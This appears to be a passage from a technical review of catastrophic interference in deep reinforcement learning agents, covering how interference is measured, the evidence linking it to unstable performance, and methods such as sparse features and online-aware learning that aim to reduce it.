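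A further experiment in Cart-pole shows a limit of the proxy. The authors split each update in two to measure separately the Expected Tail Interference caused by the network's last layer and by the layers below it. They did this for ordinary training, training with smaller steps in the last layer, and a network with a sparse representation, in which only a few units respond to each input.

| Training method | Rollouts: lower layers | Rollouts: last layer | Proxy: lower layers | Proxy: last layer |
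|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.05 | 18.23 | 0.22 | 1.02 |
| Smaller steps in last layer | 3.83 | 14.05 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| Sparse representation | 3.48 | 5.09 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

The two measures have different units, so only the order of the values is comparable. With the first two methods, both measures show much more interference from the last layer. With the sparse representation, the rollouts still show slightly more interference from the last layer, but the proxy wrongly shows less.

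Cart-pole also favours the proxy, because its deterministic dynamics remove one source of error. The validation used a DQN without a target network, although most practical versions have one. Strong correlations in two small environments make it reasonable to use the proxy to compare similar agents on similar tasks, but they do not show how well it would work on Atari games.

### Four levels of interference

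By 2023, Liu and colleagues had defined interference as loss of accuracy, which had previously been a proxy for it. They argue that interference damages the knowledge in an agent's value estimates, and that this may not affect behaviour for several steps, if at all. Behaviour can also get worse for other reasons, such as when the agent gives up reward to explore.

They also simplified the agent. In DQN, the policy that collects data can change at every step. Their variant, Deep Q-iteration, keeps the policy fixed for an iteration of 100 to 400 steps, while the agent only improves its value estimates for that policy. The agent then switches to the policy that is greedy for the new estimates. A rise in error within an iteration therefore cannot come from a change of policy.

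The paper defines interference at four levels, starting with a single state and action. If θ and θ′ are the weights before and after an update, then

Accuracy Change(s, a) = E[δ(θ′) | s, a]² − E[δ(θ) | s, a]².

Each expectation is the average TD error over the rewards and next states that can follow action a in state s. A positive result means the estimate has moved further from its target, which is interference.

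Update Interference covers many states. It is the average Accuracy Change over a distribution d of states and actions, such as a store of past experience, with zero in place of any negative result:

Update Interference = max(E_d[Accuracy Change(s, a)], 0).

Averaging this over the updates in iteration k gives

Iteration Interference(k) = E[Update Interference at a random step of iteration k].

Interference Across Iterations then describes a longer stretch of training by its worst tenth:

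Interference Across Iterations = E[X | X ≥ 90th percentile of X],

where X is the Iteration Interference of a randomly chosen iteration. Over 200 iterations, this is the mean of the worst 20. As in the 2020 paper, the authors focus on the tail because a few very damaging iterations could destabilize learning and yet hardly affect the overall mean.

Negative values become zero before averaging over time, so later improvements do not offset earlier damage. If one update raises the average squared error by 0.1 and the next lowers it by 0.1, the net change is zero, but their average Update Interference is 0.05. The measure can therefore be high even for an agent that is learning well.

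Averaging within each iteration also makes isolated harmful updates harder to detect. If one update has an interference of 2 and the other 199 are harmless, the iteration's average rises by only 0.01. Averaging only the worst 10% of individual updates, as in the 2020 paper, would give 0.1 for the same 200 updates.

### Why squared TD errors are enough

Accuracy Change contains the square of an average TD error, but a stored transition supplies only one sample of that error. Squaring each sample and then averaging gives a different number:

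E[δ² | s, a] = E[δ | s, a]² + Var[r + γQ(s′, a′) | s, a].

The extra term is the variance of the target, which reflects chance in the environment and would remain even if the estimate were perfect.

Suppose an action ends the episode with a reward of 0 or 2, each equally likely. An estimate of 1 is correct, so the expected TD error is 0, but the sampled errors are −1 and +1, and their average square is 1. An update for another state then shifts the estimate to 1.5. The expected error becomes −0.5, whose square is 0.25. The sampled errors become −1.5 and +0.5, whose average square is 1.25. The squared expected error and the average squared sampled error both rise by 0.25, because the reward's variance of 1 is the same before and after the update and cancels in the difference.

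Liu and colleagues identify two cases in which this cancellation is exact. In a deterministic environment, the variance is zero. With a target network, the next-state values stay fixed during the update, so the variance does not change.

If neither condition holds, an update can change the variance of the target. Suppose an action brings no reward and leads with equal probability to a state worth 1 or a state worth −1, and that γ is 0.9. If an update changes these values to 1.1 and −1.1, the average target is still 0, but its variance rises from 0.81 to 0.98. The sampled measure then shows a loss of 0.17, even though accuracy has not changed. The authors expect the variance to change little in a single update, and the remaining differences to become negligible when averaged over many states. This is plausible, but the differences would not cancel if learning steadily spread apart the values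 of possible next states, as it might early in training.

With B stored transitions, the estimate is therefore

Update Interference ≈ max((1/B) Σ [δᵢ(θ′)² − δᵢ(θ)²], 0).

The experiments used a reservoir of 1,000 transitions. Sampling noise makes the estimate slightly too high, because replacing negative values with zero removes only downward errors. If the true average change is zero and the sampled averages are normally distributed around it with standard deviation σ, the clipped values average about 0.4σ.

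Measuring Accuracy Change takes less computation than computing gradient alignment. It requires one forward pass per transition, provided that the errors measured after one update are reused as the starting errors for the next, whereas gradient alignment requires a forward and a backward pass. Gradient alignment is also only the first-order approximation of the same difference in squared errors, so when a large step makes an estimate overshoot its target, it can miss a loss of accuracy that Accuracy Change records.

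Before an update, gradients can show which pairs of training examples conflict, which is an advantage over Update Interference. Update Interference is measured after the update and gives only the loss of accuracy caused by the whole batch.

### What the average hides

Suppose a researcher measures the squared errors on four transitions before and after an update. In case 1, the errors change from 1.0, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.4, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. Case 2 is the same except that the first error falls further, to 0.1.

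| Transition | Before | After, case 1 | Change, case 1 | After, case 2 | Change, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | +0.4 | 0.9 | +0.4 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | +0.4 | 0.6 | +0.4 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.50 | +0.05 | 0.425 | −0.025 |

Update Interference is 0.05 in case 1 and zero in case 2, although the damage to the second and third transitions is the same in both. In case 2, the larger improvement in the first transition outweighs this damage.

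To measure total harm, a researcher could average only the increases in error, counting every decrease as zero. This gives 0.2 in both cases. But almost any update to a shared network makes some estimates worse, so this average would rarely be zero, and it would not distinguish an update that does more harm than good from one whose benefits far exceed its side effects. Update Interference is better suited to making that distinction over the chosen states, but less suited to detecting lost accuracy in rarely visited states, because they have little weight in the average.

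Churn avoids the offsetting by ignoring the direction of each change. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, define it as the average distance between a network's outputs before and after an update, over a reference batch that shares no inputs with the training batch. Excluding the training batch is a further difference from Update Interference, whose test transitions may include some that the agent has just trained on. For value estimates, churn is the average absolute change:

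churn = E[ |Q(s, a) after − Q(s, a) before| ].

The table gives enough information to calculate churn if the four transitions are outside the training batch, their targets stay fixed and no error changes sign. The first estimate then moves by 1 − √0.4 = 0.37 in case 1 and by 1 − √0.1 = 0.68 in case 2. Averaged over all four transitions, churn is 0.23 in case 1 and 0.31 in case 2. It is higher in case 2, which has the better outcome, because the additional change was an improvement. Churn is useful for measuring an update's uncontrolled effects on the rest of the network. Tang and Berseth cite earlier work on a variant of DQN in which a single update changed the greedy action in about 10% of the states in the replay buffer. That is a large side effect, but the percentage does not show how many of the new actions were worse.

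Averages conceal losses over longer periods too. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, address this for language models by keeping a separate record for each problem. Attained gain is how far the model's best pass@1 on a problem so far exceeds its initial pass@1. Unrecovered loss is how far its current pass@1 is below that best. Averaged over all problems,

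net gain = attained gain − unrecovered loss.

In one experiment, researchers collected the successful answers that a model produced during reinforcement learning, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on them in the same order. For a model with 3 billion parameters, average pass@1 on competition mathematics rose by 7.7 percentage points. The model had gained 15.6 points but lost 7.9 of them, about half, by the end of training.

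The decomposition shows that a rising average is no evidence that losses are small, but it does not identify the cause of a loss. A model may get worse at a problem because of updates for other problems or a bad update for that problem itself. Measurement error can also look like forgetting, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be an overestimate.

### Judging an agent by its own targets

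Update Interference compares an agent's estimates with targets that may be wrong. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the aim is to approach the true values Q^π, but they use the agent's own targets to find out whether an update interfered with the objective the agent was pursuing. They also point out that the Bellman error gives an upper bound on the distance from the true values.

This bound leaves a lot of room. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, write Δ for the value error, the gap between an estimate and the true value of a fixed policy, and show that

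Bellman error(s, a) = Δ(s, a) − γ E[Δ(s′, a′)].

Errors with the same sign at successive states therefore cancel. This is also why the smooth errors in the analysis by Lyle and colleagues produced such a weak learning signal. With γ = 0.99, an average absolute Bellman error of 1 can correspond to an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

In an extreme case, the measure can indicate severe interference when an estimate becomes perfect. Suppose state s leads to state u, and the agent's estimates for both are 10 too high. The target for s is then 9.9 too high, so the TD error at s has size only 0.1. If an update for another state completely corrects the estimate for s, that estimate is then 9.9 below its target. Accuracy Change at s is 98.01 − 0.01 = 98, although the value error has fallen from 10 to 0.

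A second problem arises if u is missing from the stored transitions, because nothing then constrains its estimate. The agent can have a Bellman error of zero at s with an arbitrarily large value error, as long as its estimates for s and u are wrong in matching ways.

Fujimoto and colleagues found both problems in simulated robot tasks. They compared a method that directly minimizes the Bellman error with fitted Q-evaluation, which, like DQN, trains towards targets from a frozen network. Each method had to estimate the values of a fixed expert policy. On data from that policy, the first method had the lower Bellman error but typically the higher value error. The contrast was greater on data from a noisy version of the policy. In the humanoid task, with half of the actions chosen at random, the first method had a mean squared Bellman error of 0.07 and a value error equal to 63% of the average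 true value. Fitted Q-evaluation had a Bellman error of 484 and a value error of 10%.

These comparisons are between different algorithms, while Update Interference compares one network with itself a single step later. The evidence is more favourable within a single algorithm, where Fujimoto and colleagues found a strong correlation between Bellman error and value error on data from the policy under evaluation. They suggest that value functions trained in the same way have similar biases. The measure is less trustworthy on data from a replay buffer, which comes from many earlier policies, and for comparing interference between agents with different algorithms, which researchers often want to do.

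A target network stops changes in the variance of the targets from distorting the measured change in squared error, but it does not solve the problem, because the error is still the distance to a frozen target. Fujimoto and colleagues found that the loss used in fitted Q-evaluation, which is also a distance to a frozen target, was no more closely related to value error than the Bellman error was. The measure also excludes the effects of refreshing the target network. The targets may jump and the errors may rise sharply, but this does not count as interference because the value network has not been updated.

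A more fundamental objection is that accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting is Everywhere*, point out that a learner can perform well with false beliefs, or lose knowledge without any immediate effect on its performance. They also criticize performance measures for combining the harm new learning does to old abilities with the benefits it brings them, as the average in Update Interference does. They define forgetting as a loss of information from the learner's earlier state, visible as an inconsistency in its predictions about future data, and do not count changes that new evidence justifies.

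The two approaches can give different results even for an ideal learner. Sanati and colleagues prove that exact Bayesian updating never forgets. But if a Bayesian learner sees an unrepresentative run of data, its predictions can become less accurate for a while. An accuracy-based measure would count this as interference, although the learner has retained all the information in the data it has seen.

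## Whether interference explains unstable performance

Many deep reinforcement learning agents improve quickly at first and then collapse. *Improving Performance in Reinforcement Learning by Breaking Generalization in Neural Networks* (Ghiassian, Rafiee and colleagues, 2020) suggested that interference might largely explain this and other weaknesses, such as extreme sensitivity to settings. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions* (2025) claims more firmly that an agent unable to learn continually will override its earlier skills, so its performance will deteriorate even on a single task.

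Interference is only one of many possible explanations for unstable performance. *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that performance varied more in deep reinforcement learning than in supervised learning, and it lists network design, randomness in the environment, hardware and delays in real-time systems among the possible sources. Finding interference in an unstable agent therefore doesn't show that interference caused the instability. If it did, agents with more interference should perform worse than otherwise similar agents, and protecting an agent from interference should improve its performance.

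### Rank correlations in two small tasks

Liu and colleagues (2020) trained DQN agents in Cart-pole and the Two-Room environment. They varied the sizes of the network, replay buffer and training batches, and how often the agent refreshed its target network, if it had one. These settings allow 135 combinations.

The study compared interference with four measures of performance. Average return is measured over the second half of training. Consecutive stable performance is the longest unbroken stretch above a threshold, as a share of all training steps. Sample efficiency is higher the sooner an agent first stays above the threshold for 500 steps. Stable average return combines average return with the mean of the worst 10% of returns, which penalizes agents that occasionally collapse.

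The researchers used Kendall's rank correlation, which depends only on how the agents rank in interference and in performance. The coefficient is the share of agent pairs in which the agent with more interference performed better, minus the share in which it performed worse. With 135 agents there are 9,045 pairs. If the agent with more interference did worse in 70% of them and better in the rest, the coefficient would be 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4.

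Overall, the correlations were negative for all four measures, as the claim predicts. The main exception was in the Two-Room environment, where agents without target networks had high interference but also high average returns. Liu and colleagues measured them during the second half of their time in room two. These agents oscillated but reached high returns early, while many agents with target networks were still improving. The researchers expect longer training to remove the exception.

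These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because the two quantities overlap by definition. Expected Tail Interference is the average of the largest drops in return after single updates, and stable performance means such drops are rare. An agent whose return stayed near the maximum could not have had high interference, whatever kept it stable. The proxy measure avoids most of this overlap because it uses TD errors instead of returns. It led to similar conclusions, with slightly weaker correlations.

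### Degradation and loss of accuracy

The 2023 study by Liu and colleagues kept the two quantities apart throughout. It measured interference as a rise in squared TD error and instability as a loss of return. The second measure, Degradation, is how far an agent has fallen below its earlier best. For iteration k,

Iteration Degradation(k) = max(J₁, …, Jₖ) − Jₖ₊₁,

where Jᵢ is the expected return of the agent's i-th policy from the starting states, after a random first action. The researchers estimated each return from 50 rollouts. Degradation for a whole run is the mean of the worst 10% of these values.

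Suppose five successive policies have returns of 10, 40, 80, 30 and 75. The second and third set new records, so their Degradation is negative (−30 and −40). The fourth is 50 below the earlier best, and the fifth is 5 below it. In a task without negative rewards, an agent that never earns more than 10 cannot fall by more than 10, however badly its value estimates deteriorate. Low Degradation can therefore mean either that an agent is stable or that it has learned too little for its return to fall far.

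The researchers tested Deep Q-iteration agents in Cart-pole and in Acrobot, where a gymnast-like agent must swing its feet above the bar it hangs from. They combined three iteration lengths, three buffer sizes (1,000 to 10,000 transitions) and four network widths (64 to 512 units in each of two hidden layers), and ran each of the 36 combinations ten times. They trained these 360 agents without target networks and another 360 with them. Each agent trained for 400 iterations, and the measurements covered the last 200.

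Interference and Degradation correlated strongly among the agents with target networks. Agents without them were generally unstable, and many had the maximum Degradation. Liu and colleagues consider the interference measure uninformative for agents that learn this poorly, since such agents may have no knowledge for an update to damage. The best evidence therefore comes from the agents with target networks, which were only half of the total.

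Even there, a third factor could have caused both problems. For example, a small buffer holds less varied data, which might increase interference and also make the policy worse for unrelated reasons. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not carefully control for exploration or the contents of the buffer, and that their plots show Degradation also had other causes.

In a second experiment, the researchers first trained agents on recorded data with Implicit Q-learning, a method for learning without further interaction. Near-optimal behaviour produced 4% of the data and random behaviour the other 96%. After 70,000 updates, the agents kept learning by acting in the environment for 400 iterations. The researchers measured interference and Degradation over each block of 50 iterations, in tasks that included Acrobot, Lunar Lander and Mountain Car.

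The two measures again correlated, although a few blocks had far more interference than the rest. Comparing blocks within a run is better than comparing whole runs because it shows whether the two problems occur at around the same time, but it does not show which came first. Both might also change together as an agent settles into its new way of learning, even if neither causes the other.

### Target networks, network size and the last layer

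The two studies disagree about which design choices increase interference.

| Design choice | 2020 study | 2023 study |
|---|---|---|
| Target network in Cart-pole | More interference | Less interference |
| Target network in the other task | Less interference (Two-Room) | Less interference (Acrobot) |
| Larger hidden layers | Little effect | More interference and Degradation |

The 2023 paper does not discuss the conflict, so any explanation is conjecture. The change from returns to TD errors is probably not the main reason, since the 2020 study reached similar conclusions with both. A more likely factor is that the 2023 measure leaves out the jump in targets when a target network refreshes, while an agent without one has targets that move with every update. This difference could explain some of the apparent benefit of target networks, but not all of it, because they also reduced Degradation,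 which does not depend on targets.

The length of training may matter too. The 2020 agents had 20,000 steps in Cart-pole, while the 2023 agents had between 40,000 and 160,000. Target networks can slow learning, as they did in the Two-Room environment, so in a short run the delay might outweigh the added stability. In a longer run, agents without them have more time to collapse. The algorithms also differ in that DQN can change its policy at every step and Deep Q-iteration cannot. Neither study varied these factors one at a time.

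Experiments by Ghiassian and colleagues support the 2023 result, suggesting that replay and target networks both reduce interference in Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to climb a hill. But the researchers measured interference only while the network predicted the values of a fixed policy, so these findings may not apply to agents that are still improving their behaviour.

The disagreement about network size is harder to explain. The 2023 study included networks with 64 units per layer, smaller than any in the 2020 study, which could have made an effect of size easier to see. This is unlikely to fully explain the disagreement, because even among the 2023 study's larger networks, those with 512 units stood out for interference and Degradation in Cart-pole.

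Larger networks can also perform worse for other reasons. *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that the scores of DQN and Rainbow, an agent that adds several improvements to DQN, fell consistently as their networks grew. In the deeper networks, the gradients shrank almost to zero, so the early layers would have received hardly any learning signal. This finding does not refute Liu and colleagues' result, because they varied the width of their networks, not the depth. But researchers cannot treat a large network's poor performance as a sign of interference without measuring the interference.

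The 2020 study compared network layers in Cart-pole and found that, in ordinary training, updates to the last layer caused far more interference than updates to the layers below. Smaller steps in the last layer reduced its interference somewhat, and a sparse representation reduced it much more. Performance rose from 84.5 with ordinary training to 86.9 with smaller steps and 89.5 with a sparse representation. This is consistent with the claim that interference harms performance, but three training methods in one easy task are limited evidence, and a sparse representation may help in other ways. Liu and colleagues conclude that future methods should either protect the last layer or learn features that make its updates less harmful.

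### Restarting Atari agents at a plateau

A correlation cannot show how an agent would perform without interference. Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) came closer to testing this in *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games*. They waited until an agent's score stopped rising, then created a second agent that began every episode where the first had got stuck. The agents had separate weights, so the second could learn the later part of the game without damaging the first one's ability to reach it. If interference had caused the plateau, the second agent should be able to make progress.

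Their main example is Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player explores rooms and collects keys for rare rewards. A Rainbow agent with an added exploration reward stalled at about 6,600 points, while the second agent reached as many as 14,500. Training the original agent for longer or doubling its network's capacity did not reliably get it past its plateau. Its replay buffer already contained experience from beyond that point, so the researchers concluded that it had explored far enough but could not learn from the new states without damaging its play in earlier ones.

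They then repeated the experiment across the full set of Atari games, with ordinary Rainbow and DQN agents.

| Change | Median improvement over the original agent |
|---|---|
| Second Rainbow agent, one starting point | 25.0% |
| Second Rainbow agent, several starting points | 11.9% |
| Second DQN agent, one starting point | 17.0% |
| Original Rainbow agent, twice the training | 3.3% |
| Rainbow agent, twice the network capacity | 7.4% |

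The second agent improved on the first in 75% of games with Rainbow and about 74% with DQN. The gain was smaller with several starting points, which Fedus and colleagues attribute to the greater need to generalize. The paper reports a median improvement of 7.4% for the larger network in one place and none in an appendix. Both figures are far below the gain from restarting.

The experiment removes interference between the two parts of the game, but it also changes the training data. The second agent spends all its time beyond the plateau, while the first has to play its way there in every episode. The first agent's buffer contained some later experience, but that may not have been enough. A useful control would be a single network that starts some episodes at the beginning and others at the plateau. If it progressed as far as the second agent while still playing the opening well, the extra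 practice would explain the gain without separate weights. The experiment controlled for training time, network capacity and initial weights, but did not include this test. The restart point was also the highest-scoring moment of a recorded game, so an unusually good game might have given the second agent a head start.

Loss of plasticity is a less likely explanation. If the first network had become unable to learn, a copy of it should also have failed to improve, while a newly initialized network should have made progress. Fedus and colleagues tried both and found only small differences. Rainbow did somewhat better with the copied weights, and DQN did somewhat better with new ones.

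Plasticity loss does affect both kinds of agent in other settings. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that DQN and Rainbow could lose the ability to learn when the environment kept changing, with only a tiny fraction of their units still active. Changing the activation function, which determines how each unit responds to its input, reduced the plasticity loss but did not resolve catastrophic interference. The two problems are therefore at least partly separate, though they may be connected. *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn* (Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) found that churn increased as agents lost plasticity.

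Fedus and colleagues also measured how training on one part of a game affected the network's accuracy in other parts. They divided each game into segments by the player's score, trained a Rainbow agent on transitions from one segment with the target network frozen, and recorded the change in TD error in every segment.

| Game | Did the second agent make significant progress? | TD errors in other segments |
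|---|---|---|
| Pong | No | Generally fell |
| Qbert | No | Usually fell, but rose at the start of the game |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Yes | Rose in all the others of the first five segments |
| Breakout | Yes | Often rose, especially in earlier segments after training on later ones |

Restarting helped in the two games with strong interference between segments, but not in the two where learning mostly generalized. This supports the interference explanation over a general benefit from restarting. However, four games are a small sample, and the researchers selected them when they already knew the restart results.

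The harm that Fedus and colleagues found in Montezuma's Revenge is compatible with the tiny effects that Bengio and colleagues found in other Atari games. Bengio and colleagues measured the effect of an update on moments up to 30 steps away, while Fedus and colleagues trained on whole segments and tested distant parts of the game. An update can have little effect on neighbouring moments even if many updates together reduce the agent's accuracy elsewhere.

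Replay did not keep the training data balanced. In Montezuma's Revenge, the Rainbow agent first trained almost entirely on the opening segment, then on a mixture, and later only on the last segment it had reached. Once it had discovered all the segments, its training shifted back and forth between them. Rainbow worsens these shifts by sampling transitions with large TD errors more often, but Fedus and colleagues note that uniform sampling can also cause them, because an agent collects more data wherever it is currently exploring.

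### Transfer and larger agents

Interference might also affect how well an agent's knowledge carries over to new tasks. In *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Miahi and colleagues (2022) trained DQN agents to reach one goal in a maze, then froze the layers that turn the image of the maze into features. New agents had to learn to reach each of 173 goals using each of 150 sets of these fixed features. The researchers compared success on the new goals with six properties of the features, including non-interference, which scores higher when updates cause smaller rises in TD error.

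The best features made the value function simpler to learn and had medium levels of sparsity and orthogonality (how little the features of different states overlap). Non-interference was not listed among their shared properties. Complete orthogonality would eliminate interference in a linear value function, but features at the extremes of any property were never the best. This agrees with the earlier evidence that agents need some influence between states to generalize.

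Wang and colleagues gave some agents the extra task of learning values for five other goals. This improved transfer with one activation function and harmed it with another. The extra task did not affect how much interference occurred, so a change in interference cannot explain either result.

However, the study measured how well agents learned new goals with fixed features, not how stable their performance was. It saved those features only after the original agent had finished 100 consecutive episodes within the time limit, which excluded the failing agents in which interference might have mattered most. Wang and colleagues had found that poorly trained agents gave inconsistent results, much as Liu and colleagues did with agents that lacked target networks.

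Recent work on larger agents offers only indirect evidence. *ASH* (2026) describes an agent that learns to play Pokémon Emerald, a long role-playing game in which later learning could easily erase early skills. The researchers restarted the game with the final version of the agent and ran it for 1.3 million steps, or six hours of play. Averaged over four attempts, it reached the game's milestones faster than it had while learning, and they found no catastrophic forgetting. Long training on one game therefore does not always destroy what an agent learned first. But the comparison was with the agent's own play as a beginner, so it could have lost some of its early-game skill and still been faster.

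Tang and Berseth tested a wider range of agents and environments and found that a method that reduced churn also improved performance. This supports the view that uncontrolled changes to an agent's outputs outside the training batch limit its performance. It is weaker evidence about interference specifically, because churn includes helpful changes as well as harmful ones.

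## Reducing interference in value-based agents

Researchers have tried to reduce interference in value-based agents in three ways. Sparse representations reduce the overlap between states, so an update for one state affects others less. Online-aware learning searches for weights at which later updates will cause little interference. Churn penalties penalize changes in the network's outputs for inputs outside the training batch, whatever the cause.

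A higher return alone does not show that one of these methods reduced interference, because the method may have helped in some other way. A method may also remove helpful influence along with the harmful kind.

### Sparse features

The sparser a representation is, the fewer active units two unrelated states have in common. Suppose the last hidden layer has 256 units and each state activates a fraction p of them. If two states activated their units independently, they would have 256p² active units in common on average. That is 64 units when half the layer is active, but fewer than 3 when a tenth is. Similar states would still activate many of the same units, so an update for one state could improve the value estimates of similar states with little effect on unrelated ones. Tile coding achieves this with hand-built features.

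Liu, Kumaraswamy and colleagues (2018), in *The Utility of Sparse Representations for Control in Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks to produce such features. They added a penalty for every unit whose average output over the data, β̂, exceeded a chosen level β:

penalty = ln(β̂/β) + β/β̂ − 1 if β̂ > β, and 0 otherwise.

With β = 0.1, a unit with an average output of 0.2 gets a penalty of 0.19, and one with an average of 0.4 gets 0.64. A unit with an average of 0.05 gets none. Applying the formula to such low-output units as well would push them to become more active. When the researchers tried this, the representation became denser than an ordinary network's in several tasks.

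To test the features without the difficulty of learning them during control, the researchers first trained each network to predict values from a batch of recorded experience. They then froze everything except the last layer and let the agent learn to act with Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning whose target uses the action the agent actually takes next. The agent learned from each step as it happened, instead of from a replay buffer.

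The four tasks were Mountain Car, Acrobot, Puddle World (a small navigation task) and Catcher, a game where the agent has to catch apples. On average over 30 runs, the agent with sparse features did about as well as one with tile coding in all four tasks. The agent with an ordinary network did poorly in all of them and learned nothing in Catcher.

Liu and colleagues tested whether overlap explained the difference by choosing a few widely separated states and counting how many of the 256 units were active in both states of each pair. They did the same for other methods of regularizing a network or making it sparse.

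| Network | Shared units, Mountain Car | Shared units, Puddle World | Control performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, with the penalty above | 16.8 | 8.8 | Good in all four tasks |
| Ordinary | 106.5 | 54.0 | Poor in all four |
| Dropout (random units switched off in training) | 72.5 | 31.2 | Poor except in Puddle World |
| Penalty on squared outputs | 30.0 | 3.8 | Good except in Catcher |
| Penalty on absolute outputs | 10.5 | 0.4 | Good only early in Mountain Car |
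| Winner-take-all (only each unit's largest outputs kept) | 24.8 | 6.5 | Ineffective |

The first three rows fit the interference explanation well. Dropout succeeded in the one task where its features were fairly sparse. The last two rows do not fit, because both networks had less overlap than the successful sparse network in Puddle World and still failed at control. The penalty on absolute outputs made many units respond only within a tiny region. In Catcher, only 2% to 3% of units were active in each state with either output penalty, which the researchers consider a possible reason for the failures there. An agent with such narrow features has to learn almost every region separately. This agrees with the maze experiments by Wang and colleagues, in which features with medium sparsity transferred best.

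Counting shared units measures influence rather than interference. The measure is also crude, because a unit with a weak output counts as much as one with a strong output. The researchers came closer to observing interference when they tracked the estimated values of five states in Puddle World during learning. With sparse features and with dropout, the estimates kept their correct order and settled near the true values. The other networks in the comparison gave inaccurate estimates that tended to fall together, as if a drop in one state's estimate had spread to all of them. But the researchers did not measure how much an update for one state raised the error in another.

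The choice of optimizer also confounds the comparison. Agents with sparse features used plain gradient steps of decreasing size, while those with dense features used RMSProp, which did worse than Adam in the Two-Room gridworld. The researchers tuned the step sizes over a wide range, and the optimizer seems unlikely to explain a complete failure to learn, but it could account for part of the gap.

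### Online-aware learning

Ordinary training reduces the error of the current weights. Online-aware learning, which Liu and colleagues tested in their 2023 study, reduces the error that the weights will have after several more updates. Its objective is

J(θ) = E_B[L_B(Uⁿ(θ))],

where B is a set of stored transitions, L_B is the average squared TD error on them, and Uⁿ(θ) is the result of starting from the weights θ and making n updates on data from B. Suppose that two settings of the weights both have an average error of 0.5. Ten ordinary updates would lower it to 0.2 from one setting and raise it to 0.6 from the other. Ordinary training has no reason to prefer either, but the online-aware objective favours the setting that leads to 0.2. Because it rewards helpful influence as well as penalizing harm, it does not push the network towards a lookup table.

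Optimizing J exactly requires second derivatives, since the agent has to work out how a change in the starting weights would affect each of the n updates. A method called MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning) does this. Reptile is a cheaper alternative that needs only ordinary gradients. The agent copies its weights and trains the copy for n inner updates, each on a random batch from the replay buffer. It then moves its real weights a fraction α of the way towards the copy's final weights θₙ:

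θ ← θ + α(θₙ − θ).

For example, if α is 0.3 and the inner updates move a weight from 2.0 to 2.6, the weight's new value is 2.18. The agent then discards the copy and repeats the procedure at its next step. Liu and colleagues tried 5, 10 and 20 inner updates, with α between 0.03 and 1.

Two inner updates are enough to show how this can reduce interference. Let g₁ and g₂ be the loss gradients of two batches at the starting weights, and let a be the size of the inner steps. The agent computes its second gradient after the first step has moved the weights, so that gradient differs slightly from g₂. Averaged over the two possible orders of the batches, the copy moves by approximately

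−a(g₁ + g₂) + (a²/2)∇(g₁ · g₂).

The first term is ordinary training on both batches. The second pushes the weights towards a region where g₁ · g₂ is larger, so a step on one batch harms the other less or helps it more.

Any two consecutive gradient steps produce both terms, even in an ordinary agent, but Reptile gives more weight to the alignment term. An ordinary agent with step size αa would move about as far as the Reptile agent, but its alignment term would be only α times as large. With α = 0.1, Reptile therefore puts ten times as much weight on alignment as that agent does. The derivation assumes fixed targets, so it describes agents with target networks better than agents without them.

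Liu and colleagues present two earlier methods as instances of the same idea. Javed and White developed OML in 2019 for supervised learning from a fixed dataset. Its inner updates change only the last few layers and use a correlated sequence of examples, much like the data an agent collects while exploring. An outer update then uses MAML to adjust the earlier layers so that their features allow learning from such a sequence with little interference. MER, which Riemer and colleagues introduced in 2018, applies Reptile to the whole network. It draws its batches from a reservoir of past experience, prioritizes current examples, and adds a second Reptile step that averages the weights across batches. Liu and colleagues also tested versions with MAML and with OML's division of the network, but the Reptile version consistently did better.

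### Online-aware agents with and without target networks

The main comparison used Deep Q-iteration without target networks in Acrobot and Cart-pole, with 30 runs for each method. Every agent changed its real weights once per step. The plain agent trained on batches of 64 transitions. Another used batches 10 to 40 times larger, because an online-aware agent's inner updates let it use more data per step. Another agent trained directly for gradient alignment by drawing two batches and adding to its objective a bonus proportional to the dot product of their loss gradients.

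Online-aware learning substantially reduced both Interference Across Iterations and Degradation, and improved the return. Larger batches generally performed poorly and in two cases increased interference. Training for gradient alignment reduced interference much less than online-aware learning did.

The larger batches failed, so the benefit did not come simply from processing more data. Tuning is not a good explanation either. The researchers tried 48 combinations of settings for the online-aware agent and only 12 for the plain one, but they tried 60 for gradient alignment. They also selected the settings by return, not by interference. The online-aware agent may still have benefited from making 5 to 20 small updates in sequence at every step, which none of the other agents did. Running an ordinary agent with the same number of sequential updates would have tested this.

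Training directly for alignment worked less well than a method that encourages it indirectly. One possible reason is that alignment measures only the first-order effect of a single small step, while the online-aware objective accounts for several steps of realistic size. Another is that the dot product contains the two TD errors. Doubling both errors makes a positive dot product four times larger, so the bonus partly rewards the agent for being wrong in the same direction at many states. Liu and colleagues did not test either explanation.

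This study measured interference instead of inferring it from returns. However, the measure is close to what the method optimizes, since both use squared TD errors on stored transitions. The fall in Degradation is more independent evidence because it depends only on returns.

The interference measure was less reliable in Acrobot because plain agents without target networks often learned poorly there. Liu and colleagues take the large improvement from online-aware learning as a sign that interference caused the poor learning, but they acknowledge that their measure could not establish this.

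They therefore repeated the comparison with target networks, where there was less interference to remove. They used hidden layers of 512 units because networks of this size had shown the most interference in earlier experiments.

| Agent | Acrobot, with target networks | Cart-pole, with target networks |
|---|---|---|
| Online-aware | Slight improvement | Clear improvement |
| Gradient alignment | Between plain and online-aware | Between plain and online-aware |
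| The "larger" agent | Better than online-aware | Worse than plain |

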